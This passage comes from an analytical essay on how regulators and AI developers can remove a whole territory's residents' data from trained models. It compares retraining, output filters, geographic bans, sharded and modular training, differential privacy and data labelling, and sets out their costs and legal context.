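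They also consider the objection that a retrained model may be the wrong standard, because it might not behave as anyone wants. It may still use other sources to answer questions about the removed material, and it may invent answers where it has lost the evidence. They reply that both are expected results of removing data, and that anyone who wants stricter behaviour is asking for a policy on outputs. This seems right, but it means the regulator has to decide whether to order such a policy too, because an order only to remove the data does not protect residents from a model that guesses correctly.

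### Who may keep what the model learned

Comparing a model with the retrained reference can show how much it gained from the residents' records, but not whether the company must give up that gain. The legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the imprint that training data leaves on a model an "algorithmic shadow". Deleting the data doesn't remove this shadow, so Li proposes destroying the model as a remedy.

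The best argument for this view is that a company that can keep what its model learned has good reason to collect data unlawfully, train quickly and delete the files once a regulator objects. A fine may cost less than the model earns. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) recounts similar arguments from FTC officials. One commissioner described the Everalbum order as making the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

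The argument is particularly strong for a whole population because posts that each have a negligible effect on a model can together teach it the local dialect. Under a rule based only on individual contributions, the company could keep a model with that skill.

The opposing view is that a general skill is not personal data. The ability to compare faces doesn't describe any one person, and the network would have learned nearly the same skill from other people's pictures. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority went further and suggested that language models don't store personal data at all, so rights such as erasure apply only to their inputs and outputs. The authority offered this as a contribution to debate, not as guidance, and the European Data Protection Board later declined to assume that every model is anonymous.

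Wilf-Townsend sees real advantages in destroying models but argues that the FTC's usual "in whole or in part" wording can make the remedy grossly disproportionate. FTC officials compare the remedy to disgorgement, but disgorgement takes only the gains that wrongdoing caused, and the FTC's wording requires no such link. Without that link, a small claim in a private lawsuit could threaten a company's most valuable product. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would work. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* notes that the remedy's scope has expanded significantly since the FTC first used it in 2019, which makes such limits more important.

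The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether a skill is personal data, which affects whether a right to erasure covers it. The other is whether a company may keep what it gained by breaking the law, and the answer could be no even if the skill is not personal data.

The gap between the current model and the retrained reference is a fair measure of that gain, because it excludes what the model would have learned from lawful data anyway. In the worked example, the gap might be close to zero on general tests but large on the local dialect. Replacing the model with the retrained reference removes that gain. Taking away the rest of the model as well needs further justification, such as deliberate wrongdoing.

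### Blocking the outputs

A regulator may want to limit an ability regardless of which training data it came from. For example, it may want to prevent anyone from using the model to identify residents from a photograph. Removing the population's data can't achieve this, so the company would have to use output suppression.

A filter has to recognise what it blocks. To hide residents from face search, the company must keep vectors of their faces, as with Clearview's opt-out in Illinois, but the order told it to delete those vectors. Bogen and colleagues describe an earlier case of this problem, in which Facebook asked people to upload the intimate pictures of themselves they wanted blocked.

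Text filters are also imprecise. One that blocks "Jennifer Lee" affects everyone with that name, and it may let through a description of her that doesn't name her. Yoon and colleagues note that users can sometimes get past suppression by rephrasing a question or asking in another language. If a company has published the model's weights, anyone can run it without the filter.

Changing the face network avoids some of these problems. Öztürk and colleagues fine-tuned their network so that, for 1,000 chosen people, it would no longer match different pictures of the same person. Their strongest method assigns each picture its own direction, nearly perpendicular to all the others, and trains the network to point the picture's vector that way. Before fine-tuning, the network matched 91.2 percent of pairs of pictures of the same person. Afterwards, it matched none of the pairs used in fine-tuning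 and 10.6 percent of pairs of other pictures of these people.

Blocking these people also lowered the network's success on other people outside its training data, from 74.4 to 55.3 percent in the strict search. With 5,000 people blocked instead, the success rate fell to 29.5 percent. A gentler method, which pushes each person's most similar pictures apart, kept it at 64.9 percent with 1,000 people blocked and 58.0 percent with 5,000. Neither method's results are encouraging for a province with millions of residents.

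Someone who already knows that several old pictures show the same person can also partly undo the blocking by averaging the pictures' vectors. With the strongest method, a new picture matched such an average 27 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a single old picture. The company would therefore have to delete its old grouped vectors too.

The method also needs several pictures of each person, labelled by identity. None of the blocked people had been in the network's original training data, so the researchers had to train it on their faces to make it fail on them. A company that did this for a whole province would have to build the kind of labelled face collection that a privacy regulator is trying to prevent.

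### Bans on serving a territory

A regulator can instead restrict who uses the system, as the British Columbia order does by barring Clearview from serving clients there. This prevents some harm, since local police can no longer search for residents through the company. But the ban applies only to clients in the province, while the order's other terms apply to data from the province, so a police force in Seattle could still search for someone who lives in Vancouver.

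The EU's highest court accepted a similar limit in a 2019 Google case that Bogen and colleagues discuss. When a person has the right to have a link removed from searches for their name, Google must remove it from all EU versions of its search engine. It must also take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people searching from inside the EU from reaching the link. The court did not require removal worldwide, so someone searching from New York may still find the link.

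Such bans require knowing where a user is, which a VPN can hide. They also deprive residents of the service. X warned in 2024 that an order against training on Europeans' posts might affect its ability to offer the platform in the EU at all, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. Most residents would lose little from a ban on face search for the police, but a ban on a translation or speech tool could leave them worse off than the original training did.

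### When the model serves residents worse

Removing residents' data can leave them with a worse product. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that Meta and X have warned that models trained without European users' data would respond poorly to local nuances. Both companies had a strong interest in making this argument, because the Irish regulator was pressing them to stop or delay training. The argument is still plausible, particularly for smaller languages and regional dialects. A company that makes this argument will also find it harder to claim later that the residents' records contributed nothing to its model.

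The face results suggest that the loss of accuracy can differ between women and men. Dulhanty and Wong found that, for people in its training data, ArcFace ranked the right picture first in 80.9 percent of searches for women and 78.5 percent for men. For people outside the training data, the figures were 74.2 and 77.3 percent. Accuracy was therefore almost 7 points lower for women outside the data but only about 1 point lower for men, perhaps because the training data contained more men. Whether lower accuracy harms people depends on the product. A resident may be glad that a police search is less likely to find her, but unhappy if her phone fails to recognise her.

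Approximate unlearning can make a model's answers differ more between demographic groups. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested methods that make an image model forget a whole demographic group. Two methods reduced accuracy on that group to zero but widened the gap between groups in how often the model gave a particular answer. On a scale where 0 means no gap, the gap rose from 0.73 to 0.97 with one method and 0.96 with the other. Another method narrowed the gap to 0.53 but left the model 64.3 percent accurate on the group it was meant to forget.

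Average accuracy did not reveal how errors shifted between groups. The method with the highest accuracy on the retained data, 82.75 percent, also had the worst score for such shifts. These methods try to make the model fail completely on a group, which retraining normally wouldn't do, so the results are mainly a reason not to make complete failure the target.

*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) proposes a benchmark that is closer to a population order. It tests models that handle both text and images, using forget sets drawn partly or entirely from one demographic group. A method should make the model stop recalling the removed people without making it biased against others in their group. The benchmark checks for this bias on people who were not in the training data.

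A company can find out what caused a loss in accuracy by testing three models on new data from residents who have agreed to take part. Suppose the original speech recogniser understands 90 percent of their sentences, a reference model retrained without the residents' data understands 86 percent, and the unlearned model understands 79 percent. The first 4 points are lost because the data was left out, and any company that obeys the order has to accept that loss. The unlearning method caused the other 7 points of loss, which the company should repair or retrain to avoid.

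The company could recover some of the 4 points by paying residents to record new speech for training. The model would then learn the dialect again, but from recordings that people had agreed to provide.

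## Retraining from scratch and what it leaves unsolved

If unlearning leaves traces in the weights or damages the model too much, the company can discard the weights and retrain on the retain set, starting from new random values. The result is exact by definition because it is a retrained reference. The company doesn't need to know the shape of the loss, add noise or decide when to stop gradient ascent.

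Lawyers and regulators also turn to retraining. In *Machine Unlearning*, the law firm Farella Braun + Martel says it appears to be the cleanest method for generative models, but "prohibitively expensive and nearly impossible" for large language models. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion mentions retraining as something a company can offer when a regulator is considering harsher measures. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) recommend exact or certified methods for legally significant deletion requests, because these methods leave a record the company can defend in an audit. They recommend adding filters for everyday safety.

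### Exact for the list, incomplete for the order

Retraining fully removes the records on the list, but only those. The strict search has a recall of 80 percent, so the company retrains on data that still include 400,000 resident records, one-fifth of those the order covers.

Better searching may therefore achieve more than better unlearning. A rough measure of removal is the share of resident records that the search finds, multiplied by the share of their influence that the removal method erases. Retraining after the strict search gives 0.80 × 1, or 80 percent. An approximate method that erased 90 percent of the influence of the records found by the broad search would give 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. Influence doesn't combine this simply in a real network, and using the broad search means discarding 9.8 million records that the order doesn't cover. Still, when a company says it has retrained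 from scratch, the regulator should ask what share of resident records its search found.

Retraining also guarantees removal only of the data the company identified beforehand. If a resident comes forward a month later with ten posts that the search missed, the company has to retrain again to remove their influence exactly.

Strictly, exact removal requires the same training procedure as before. A company retraining a two-year-old model will probably use newer code, chips and settings, so the new model won't follow the distribution in the definition. This hardly matters to the residents, since none of the listed records affected the new weights.

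### What retraining costs

For a language model, the computation needed is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, computing the network's output takes about two operations per weight, and computing the gradient takes about four more.

Suppose each record in the worked example is 1,000 tokens of text. The retain set of 98 million records then has 98 billion tokens, and training a 1-billion-weight model on it for one pass takes about 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 410 hours, which would cost about $820 at $2 an hour. Having a language model read the 11.7 million records that the broad search flagged would cost more, nearly $6,000 at an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens.

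Commercial models are usually larger and train on far more text. Hugging Face published the training time of SmolLM3, a small open model, in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave both training time and cost in its DeepSeek-V3 technical report, released in December 2024 and revised in 2025. Meta reported the chip hours for Llama 3.1, and Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated the cost.

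| Model | Weights | Chip hours | Approximate duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 221,000 | 24 days on 384 chips | $0.4 million at $2 an hour |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2.8 million | 57 days on 2,048 chips | $5.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 30.8 million | 80 days on 16,000 chips | $170 million |

DeepSeek-V3 was cheaper to train than Llama 3.1 partly because it uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. Training cost also depends on the price per GPU-hour. At the $2 that DeepSeek assumed, Llama 3.1 would have cost about $62 million.

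DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it understates what the model cost to develop. It better reflects the cost of retraining, because the company already knows which settings work. The company would still have to repeat the safety tests, and it couldn't use the retraining chips for its next model until retraining finished.

Leading companies rarely publish what their newest models cost to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. Two more years at that rate would turn $170 million into about $1 billion. Even so, calling retraining "nearly impossible" seems too strong, since these companies periodically train new models from scratch anyway and the objection is to paying for an extra one.

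### Orders from several territories

If ten territories, each with 2 percent of the data, order removal from a model like DeepSeek-V3 within a year, retraining after each order would cost about $50 million in total. That is slightly less than ten times the original cost, because the dataset shrinks with every order. For a model that cost $170 million, the total would be about $1.5 billion. Retraining once a quarter instead would cut the total for the DeepSeek-V3 example to at most $22 million.

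Time may be the harder constraint. Ten evenly spaced orders a year would arrive every 36 or 37 days, but a training run takes 57 days. A company that restarted for each new order wouldn't finish a run until the orders stopped. If it finished each run first, an order that arrived just after a run began would take about 114 days to carry out. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models, and Clearview had six weeks to show the British Columbia commissioner evidence of compliance.

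Search errors also add up. Ten strict searches with the same error rates would miss a total of 4 million resident records, and retraining would not remove them.

### Earlier checkpoints and the next scheduled version

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. If the company saved one before the model trained on any record in the forget set, it can resume training from that checkpoint on the retained data alone. This is as good as retraining from scratch, and the company has to repeat only the part of the run that came after the checkpoint.

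Restarting from the last checkpoint that predates a whole population's data usually saves almost no training. Companies normally shuffle their training data, so if 2 million of 100 million records belong to residents, the first one appears after about 50 records, and the last clean checkpoint is effectively the random starting point. Even for one person with ten records, the first would appear on average about a tenth of the way through, so the company would have to repeat about 90 percent of the run.

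Returning to an earlier checkpoint works much better when the records entered training late and together. If a company used a platform's recent posts only in a final update, it could return to the checkpoint before that update and repeat the update without the residents' posts. It would first have to search the earlier training data to check that none of the residents' records were there.

The cheapest option is for the company to leave the residents' records out of the next version it already plans to train, so that it pays only for finding them. The European Law Institute's *Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* would amend the GDPR to allow this kind of delay. If immediate removal took disproportionate effort, a company would have to block the data from its outputs without undue delay and remove the data once removal became proportionate, for instance at the next major revision. How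 long it could wait would depend on how people use the model, how many removals are outstanding and how well the temporary block works.

With a new version every year, the average wait would be six months. Any agreement to wait must also require the company to train the new version from random weights, because a version that starts from the old weights retains what the old model learned. It must also require the company to withdraw the old version, which business customers may want to keep using for years.

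### Derived models and released weights

Replacing a model leaves its *derived models* in place, meaning those fine-tuned from it, distilled from it or trained on its outputs.

| What remains | What it would take to replace it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's fine-tuned version | Repeat the fine-tuning on the new model | Whoever still has the fine-tuning data |
| A smaller, distilled model | Distil it again from the new model | The company |
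| Synthetic training text | Discard it, or generate it again | The company, and anyone it gave the text to |
| Published weights | Every holder deletes their copy | Nobody can do this centrally |

A hospital that fine-tuned the old model on its own documents can't simply transfer those changes to the retrained model. Fine-tuning adjusted particular weights, and separately trained networks arrange their internal units differently. The hospital has to repeat the fine-tuning, and it may have deleted the data it used.

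Distilled models are easier to overlook. *Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. The small model may have learned the territory's dialect from the large model's answers without being trained on any resident's posts, so an inspector who searched its training data for those posts would find none.

A model retrained from scratch can still learn from residents' data indirectly, through synthetic text. For example, an earlier version of the model, trained on residents' posts, might have written 5 million of the 98 million retained records. The company keeps these records because no resident wrote them, and the new model learns from them some of what the earlier version had learned from residents. The new model still meets the formal definition, because the retrained reference trains on the same synthetic text. The company can avoid this by dropping the records. If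 it needs them, it has to train one model without them, use that model to write replacements and then train again, which roughly doubles the time.

Smaller tools, such as the classifier that chose which web pages to include or the *tokenizer*, which splits text into pieces according to how often they occur in a sample, can also carry traces of the removed data. Their effect is probably slight, but a company may retrain the model from scratch without rebuilding them.

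Published weights are the hardest case. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, and noyb points out that the company can hardly recall or update a model after publishing it. Meta could stop hosting the old files and change the licence for new users, but it can't delete copies on other people's computers. The European Law Institute proposes that providers supply blocking measures to the businesses that build on their models and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that those businesses apply them. That might work for customers under contract, but it won't reach anonymous users who have already downloaded the weights.

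Whether an order covers derived models depends on its wording. The phrase "in whole or in part" in the FTC's Everalbum order plausibly covers a model fine-tuned from an affected model. It is more doubtful that the phrase covers a model distilled from an affected model's outputs. A regulator that wants to cover both should name them in the order.

### When the data is gone or has to be kept

Retraining requires the retain set, which the company may have deleted to save storage or because a licence ran out. Collecting the web pages again gives a different dataset, since some have vanished and others have changed. The new crawl will also pick up recent posts by residents, so the company has to search for their data again before training.

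A *litigation hold* creates the opposite problem by requiring a company to preserve material that may be evidence in a lawsuit. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A company could face one order to erase residents' posts and another to preserve them.

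A hold forbids destroying the records but doesn't require the company to train on them, so it conflicts with only part of the regulator's order. The company can move the residents' records to a locked archive, retrain without them and delete them when the hold ends. If the hold also covers the old weights, the company can take them out of service and store them. It should get the regulator and the court to agree to this in advance, because the regulator's order would otherwise still require deletion.

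### The dispute over mixed models

In May 2025, shortly before Meta was due to start training on Europeans' public posts, noyb sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. In it, noyb argued that a successful injunction would require Meta to delete any AI system it had trained illegally, and to delete the entire model if it had mixed EU data with other data.

The argument rests on the difficulty of unlearning. Nobody can remove only what a model learned from Europeans' data, so if that has to be removed, all the weights must be discarded. On this view, it doesn't matter whether Europeans supplied 30 percent of the records or 0.1 percent.

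According to noyb, Meta replied that complying with the GDPR in this way would make AI training in the EU impossible. Meta relies on *legitimate interest*, a ground in the GDPR that lets a company process data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its interest. It has also warned that models would serve Europeans badly without their data. noyb answers that Meta could ask for consent, and that a model could learn European languages if 10 percent of Meta's users agreed, but it cites no experiment for that figure. Its better argument is that other developers have built competitive models without access to social media data.

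That month the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent injunction against the training. The ruling was a setback for noyb, which argues that the training is illegal, but it did not settle what should happen to a model if a court later agrees with noyb.

The two sides are closer on the remedy than they sound. A company that retrains properly also has to delete the old weights, or it will still have the model trained on European data. They still disagree about whether the company may keep running the old model until the replacement is ready, perhaps two months later, and whether it has to build a replacement without European data at all.

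### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering a rule on what a company must do when removal is too hard. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. One part concerns "special categories" of data, such as information about health, race, religion or political beliefs, in AI training. The draft wording, which the European Law Institute reproduces, sets out three steps:

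1. The company takes measures to avoid collecting such data.
2. If it nevertheless finds some in its datasets or its model, it removes them.
3. If removal takes disproportionate effort, it protects the data from use in outputs and from disclosure to others.

The Commission's explanation, which Pinsent Masons quotes, gives the example of memorised data whose removal would require re-engineering the model, which presumably includes retraining it from scratch. A company could then leave someone's diagnosis in the weights as long as it kept the diagnosis out of the model's answers. This is output suppression, and the person would have to trust that the filter works.

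The third step may be harder than it looks. According to IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*, the safeguards must also prevent anyone from inferring the information, which a model can sometimes guess without having trained on it.

Residency isn't a special category, so the proposal wouldn't exempt a company from removing residents' ordinary posts and photographs, though it might apply to the medical details among them. The European Law Institute's much broader alternative covers any personal data that a company has no legal ground to process, which could include all the data covered by a population order.

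The Institute would judge what effort is proportionate by considering the risk to the people concerned, the actual work involved, the company's investment, and whether the company complied with the law while developing the model. The last factor would count against a company that scraped faces without consent. The investment factor worries me more for large developers than for small ones, because a company that spends more on an unlawful model has a better argument for keeping it.

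Several bodies want the Commission's text changed. The European Law Institute supports the idea but says the removal duty seems to cancel the new permission, leaving it unclear whether companies could use special-category data even with explicit consent. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) recommends treating the three steps as an obligation throughout a system's life. The EU's data protection authorities want the scope of the conditions clarified, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

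None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected to come in February. That date now looks uncertain. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused after a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

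The Council's version may be stricter about removal. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), it allows training data to contain special-category data only incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete them unless this is technically impossible. Retraining is expensive but technically possible for anyone who still has the retained data. If the exception in the final law depends on whether deletion is possible rather than whether it is proportionate, it would help far fewer companies.

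Another article in the Council's text could reduce the number of removal orders. It says companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls this "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group reads the article as making such processing automatically lawful, which would mean a regulator often had no unlawful training to correct. Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights.

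### Destroying the model as a remedy

Legal scholars mostly treat destroying the model as the most severe of several remedies. Hutson and colleagues propose matching the remedy to the risk to people's rights or the extent of the violation, with options ranging from targeted unlearning to destroying the whole model. They cite a proposal by Achille and others that regulators choose among retraining, selective forgetting, and retraining with differential privacy, depending on how large the data problem is and how much harm it caused. Hutson and colleagues also warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability.

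Farella Braun + Martel raise the idea of restitution, which points towards retraining. Restitution restores things to how they were before the wrong, and the closest equivalent here is a model trained only on records the company was entitled to use. Destroying the model without allowing a replacement goes further than restitution and is open to Wilf-Townsend's objection about proportionality.

Destroying the weights also removes the influence of residents' data that the search missed, but only until the company trains another model on the same dataset. An order to destroy the weights therefore does little for those residents unless it also restricts how the company may use the dataset.

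## Building models from which a population can be removed

Retraining is expensive because ordinary training lets every record affect every weight. A developer can limit this before training by keeping groups of records apart, or by confining what the model learns from a group to weights that can be deleted later. Either way, the developer has to guess in advance which groups it may need to remove.

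### Training in shards

The best-known method is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training, from Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training records at random into equal groups called *shards*, with each record in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training.
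3. To answer a query, it runs the input through every model and combines the answers, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
4. To delete a record, it removes the record from its shard and retrains only that shard's model.

The removal is exact because the other models never trained on the record. With 100 shards, deleting one record takes about 1 percent of the computation needed to retrain everything. Slicing means the developer adds each shard's records in stages and saves a checkpoint before each stage, so it rarely has to retrain a shard from scratch. This makes retraining a shard after one deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average.

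According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee holds only when deletion requests don't depend on the published model. An order based on residency should usually meet that condition, but a request from someone who saw the model reproduce her address does not. Choosing each shard's records independently of the other shards extends the guarantee to such requests.

Sharding can also make the system less accurate, because each model learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing 8 records from a shopping dataset was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and removing 18 from a set of house-number pictures was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures for which the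 right category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting every model from a network already trained on public data can reduce this loss, but SISA can't then remove anything that the starting network learned.

For a scattered population, the time savings disappear. If a developer deletes K records at random from S shards, the expected number of shards it doesn't have to retrain is

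S × (1 − 1/S)^K

With 100 shards, 200 deletions leave about 13 shards untouched, and 1,000 deletions usually leave none. In the worked example, the territory's 2 million records would put about 20,000 in every shard, so the company would have to retrain all 100 models. Using more shards doesn't solve this, because even with a million shards of 100 records each, only about 13 percent would contain no resident's record, and 100 records are far too few to train a useful model.

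Bourtoule and colleagues found that the gains end at about three deletions per shard, or 300 records with 100 shards. They considered this enough for individual requests, which they expected to cover about one record in a million. The territory's order covers about 2% of records, which is 20,000 times that share.

### Sharding by territory

If the developer instead gives the territory its own shards, the residents' records fill two of the 100. When the order arrives, the developer deletes the two models trained on them and keeps running the other 98 without retraining any.

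Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by simulating a company whose users in three countries differed in how likely they were to request deletion. Grouping records by that likelihood reduced the amount of retraining, but accuracy was 94.4 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for random shards. However, the data were pictures of house numbers assigned to invented countries, so no country had its own dialect. In a real system, the two models trained on the territory might be the only ones that handled its dialect well, and the other 98 could outvote them. Residents could therefore get poor answers even before anyone ordered a removal.

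The arrangement also depends on knowing where people live. If the developer sorted its records with the strict search, the 400,000 residents' records that the search misses would end up in the other shards, about 4,000 in each. Deleting the territory's models would then be much faster than retraining after the same search, but no more complete.

Some records don't belong to a single territory. A wedding photograph, for example, may show people from three provinces. The developer could put such records in a mixed shard and retrain that shard after every order. If a regulator ordered the removal of children's data, the developer would find those records scattered across every territory's shards.

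### Components that a company can drop

Modular models avoid the vote by choosing which components to use for each piece of text. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, lets organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe how it works:

1. The developer trains a model on public data.
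2. Each data owner copies part of that model, called an *expert*, and trains the copy on its own data. The public expert and the layers that all experts share stay frozen.
3. The developer combines the experts into one model. A small component called a *router* chooses which experts process each token.
4. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its entry in the router.

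In a test with four datasets, FlexOlmo's average score was 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary model of the same general design, trained on all the data together, scored 46.3 with the same computation as FlexOlmo and 51.5 with the same amount of data, which took about twice the computation. A developer with enough computation for the larger run would therefore lose almost 4 points by keeping the datasets separate. FlexOlmo also needs more computation to answer, because its largest version uses 20 billion weights for each token, while the public model has 7 billion.

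When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. A territory could also have its own expert, and the router could send it text in the local dialect.

A company can't get the same result by deleting the experts that seem to handle the dialect in an ordinary model. *EMO* (2026), which studies models that can run with only some of their experts, concludes that a model has to learn this kind of separation during training.

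### What remains in the shared parts

Deleting an expert fully removes only the influence of data that the developer kept out of the rest of the model's training. In FlexOlmo, the public data shaped the public expert and all the shared layers. If that data included residents' posts, their influence would remain after the territory's expert was deleted. The researchers used a classifier to take news out of the public data, so any articles it missed would still influence the model after they deleted the news expert. The same would be true of any residents' records that a search missed.

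The router can also retain a slight influence from a removed owner's data. After combining the experts, FlexOlmo's developers can tune the router on public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's private data. This tuning adjusts the entries for all the experts together, so to remove an owner's influence completely, the developer would have to repeat it without the documents selected for that owner. Skipping the tuning altogether lowers the average score by about 1 point, to 46.7.

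Turning such a model into a chatbot makes separation harder. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) found that freezing the shared layers no longer worked at this stage. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 when the layers that read and produce tokens were frozen, and 46.4 when they could change. The researchers therefore let each expert's training change some or all of the shared layers, then averaged the versions. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything.

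If a company later deletes one of those experts, that expert's training data can still affect the averaged layers. The company could keep each expert's version of those layers, recalculate the average without the deleted expert's version and retrain the router. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends keeping the full average only when perfect unlearning isn't needed.

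### Separating sources inside one network

Giving every website or person its own expert would make a model impossibly large. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead give each source a small set of units within one network. In their main test, each layer had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others. Each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles used the shared units and its own random selection of 100 from the pool.

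Training on other articles keeps disturbing the shared units, so a fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's own units. When the researchers switched off an article's units, the model lost most of the facts unique to that article and kept facts that other articles repeated, much like a model retrained without the article. General performance was about the same as an ordinary model's. A little information still leaked into the shared units, especially when the articles' selections of units overlapped more.

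This design is better suited to removing one article than to removing a population. If every resident's post is a separate source, 2 million sources share the local dialect, so the network will probably store it in the shared units. Switching off all 2 million sources would then leave the dialect in the model.

Permanent deletion has the same problem as random shards. Each source uses 1.25 percent of the pool, so erasing the units of 200 sources would destroy about 92 percent of it. The company could instead leave the units in place and never activate them for those sources, but the model would still contain what it had learned from them.

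Treating the whole territory as one source would avoid both problems, if its set of units were large enough for 2 million records. The researchers removed the seven Harry Potter books as a single source, and the resulting model closely matched one trained without them. But the developer has to define the territory as a source before training. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem, and they tested only models with 1 billion weights.

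Another method can work with an incomplete list of the records to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a few of the model's units for material they might want to remove. During training, records labelled as that material can change only the reserved units, while unlabelled records can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

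The test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When 20 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the final model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on less than 1 percent of that unlabelled text. By the end of training, even unlabelled Spanish text changed mainly the reserved units.

The strict search also misses 20 percent of the records, so this result is encouraging. But Spanish differs from English in almost every word, whereas many residents write just like their neighbours across the border. The network would probably not use the reserved units for a missed post in standard English. The test also measured skill in a language, so it doesn't show whether the method would remove a missed resident's address. The models had at most 64 million weights in this test and 254 million in another, where the method needed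 about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

### Differential privacy for a group

Differentially private training usually caps the effect of each person's records and adds noise. Its guarantee has the same form as the (ε, δ) condition for approximate unlearning, but compares training with and without one person's data.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a model, but Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this limit, ε, is never zero. With ε = 0, the model couldn't learn from anyone. A developer might argue that a differentially private model needs no removal, but that isn't exactly true even for one person.

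For a population, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of people. To see why, set δ to zero and take people out of the training data one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing k people can change it by at most

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

The guarantee for the group is therefore kε. The table shows what this means when ε = 0.1 for one person and a model trained without the group would reveal a certain fact with 1 percent probability.

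| People in the group | Guarantee for the group | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 5 | No limit |

Under differential privacy, a guarantee of ε for each person becomes kε for a group of k people. If ε is 0.1 and the training data includes 100,000 residents, kε is 10,000, which guarantees nothing. Reducing kε to 1 for the whole territory would require an ε of 0.00001 for each person, and the noise would probably ruin a large model. The guarantee is weaker still if the developer protected single records instead of people, since ε is 20 times larger for someone with 20 records.

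These figures are upper limits, so the residents' real influence may be much smaller. But differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many people have in common, such as a local dialect. Differential privacy is more useful for residents whom the search misses, because it limits what the model can reveal about any one of them.

### Recording territory in advance

A developer must know roughly where its training records come from to shard them by territory, give a territory its own expert or reserve units for it. Knowing this also helps with an ordinary model, because the developer can find most of the territory's records and leave them out of the next version.

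A company can most easily record which population a piece of data comes from when it collects the data. A page's address, a profile's stated location or a geotag may be available then but gone two years later. If the company waits, it may have to guess from the text or picture, which is less accurate and more intrusive.

The main objection to labels is that they conflict with *data minimisation*, the GDPR principle that a company should hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Labels could be stolen or misused just as a list of probable residents could, and the developer would be creating them for an order that a regulator may never issue. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, accepts that developers need not keep metadata just to identify people later, but notes that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to document where their training data came from.

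The objection is much weaker if the label is coarse and comes from fields the developer already has. "British Columbia" reveals far less than coordinates, and usually less than the photograph itself. If those fields don't determine the label, the developer should write "unknown".

A useful record needs only four fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | British Columbia | Finding the records when an order arrives |
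| Date | June 2024 | Allowing for people who move |
| Source | Photo-sharing site, from a geotag | Rechecking labels if one kind of evidence proves unreliable |
| Confidence | 60% | Choosing between a strict and a broad search |

States and provinces are a sensible unit for the territory field, because the company can combine them for a national order. The field should allow more than one entry, for records such as the wedding photograph. The date should be the one the evidence refers to, such as when someone took the picture, because the company may have copied the picture years later.

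The company should set the confidence figure by checking labels against people whose residence it knows. If 60 percent of the people in a sample of photographs geotagged in British Columbia live there, every label based only on such a geotag gets a confidence of 60 percent.

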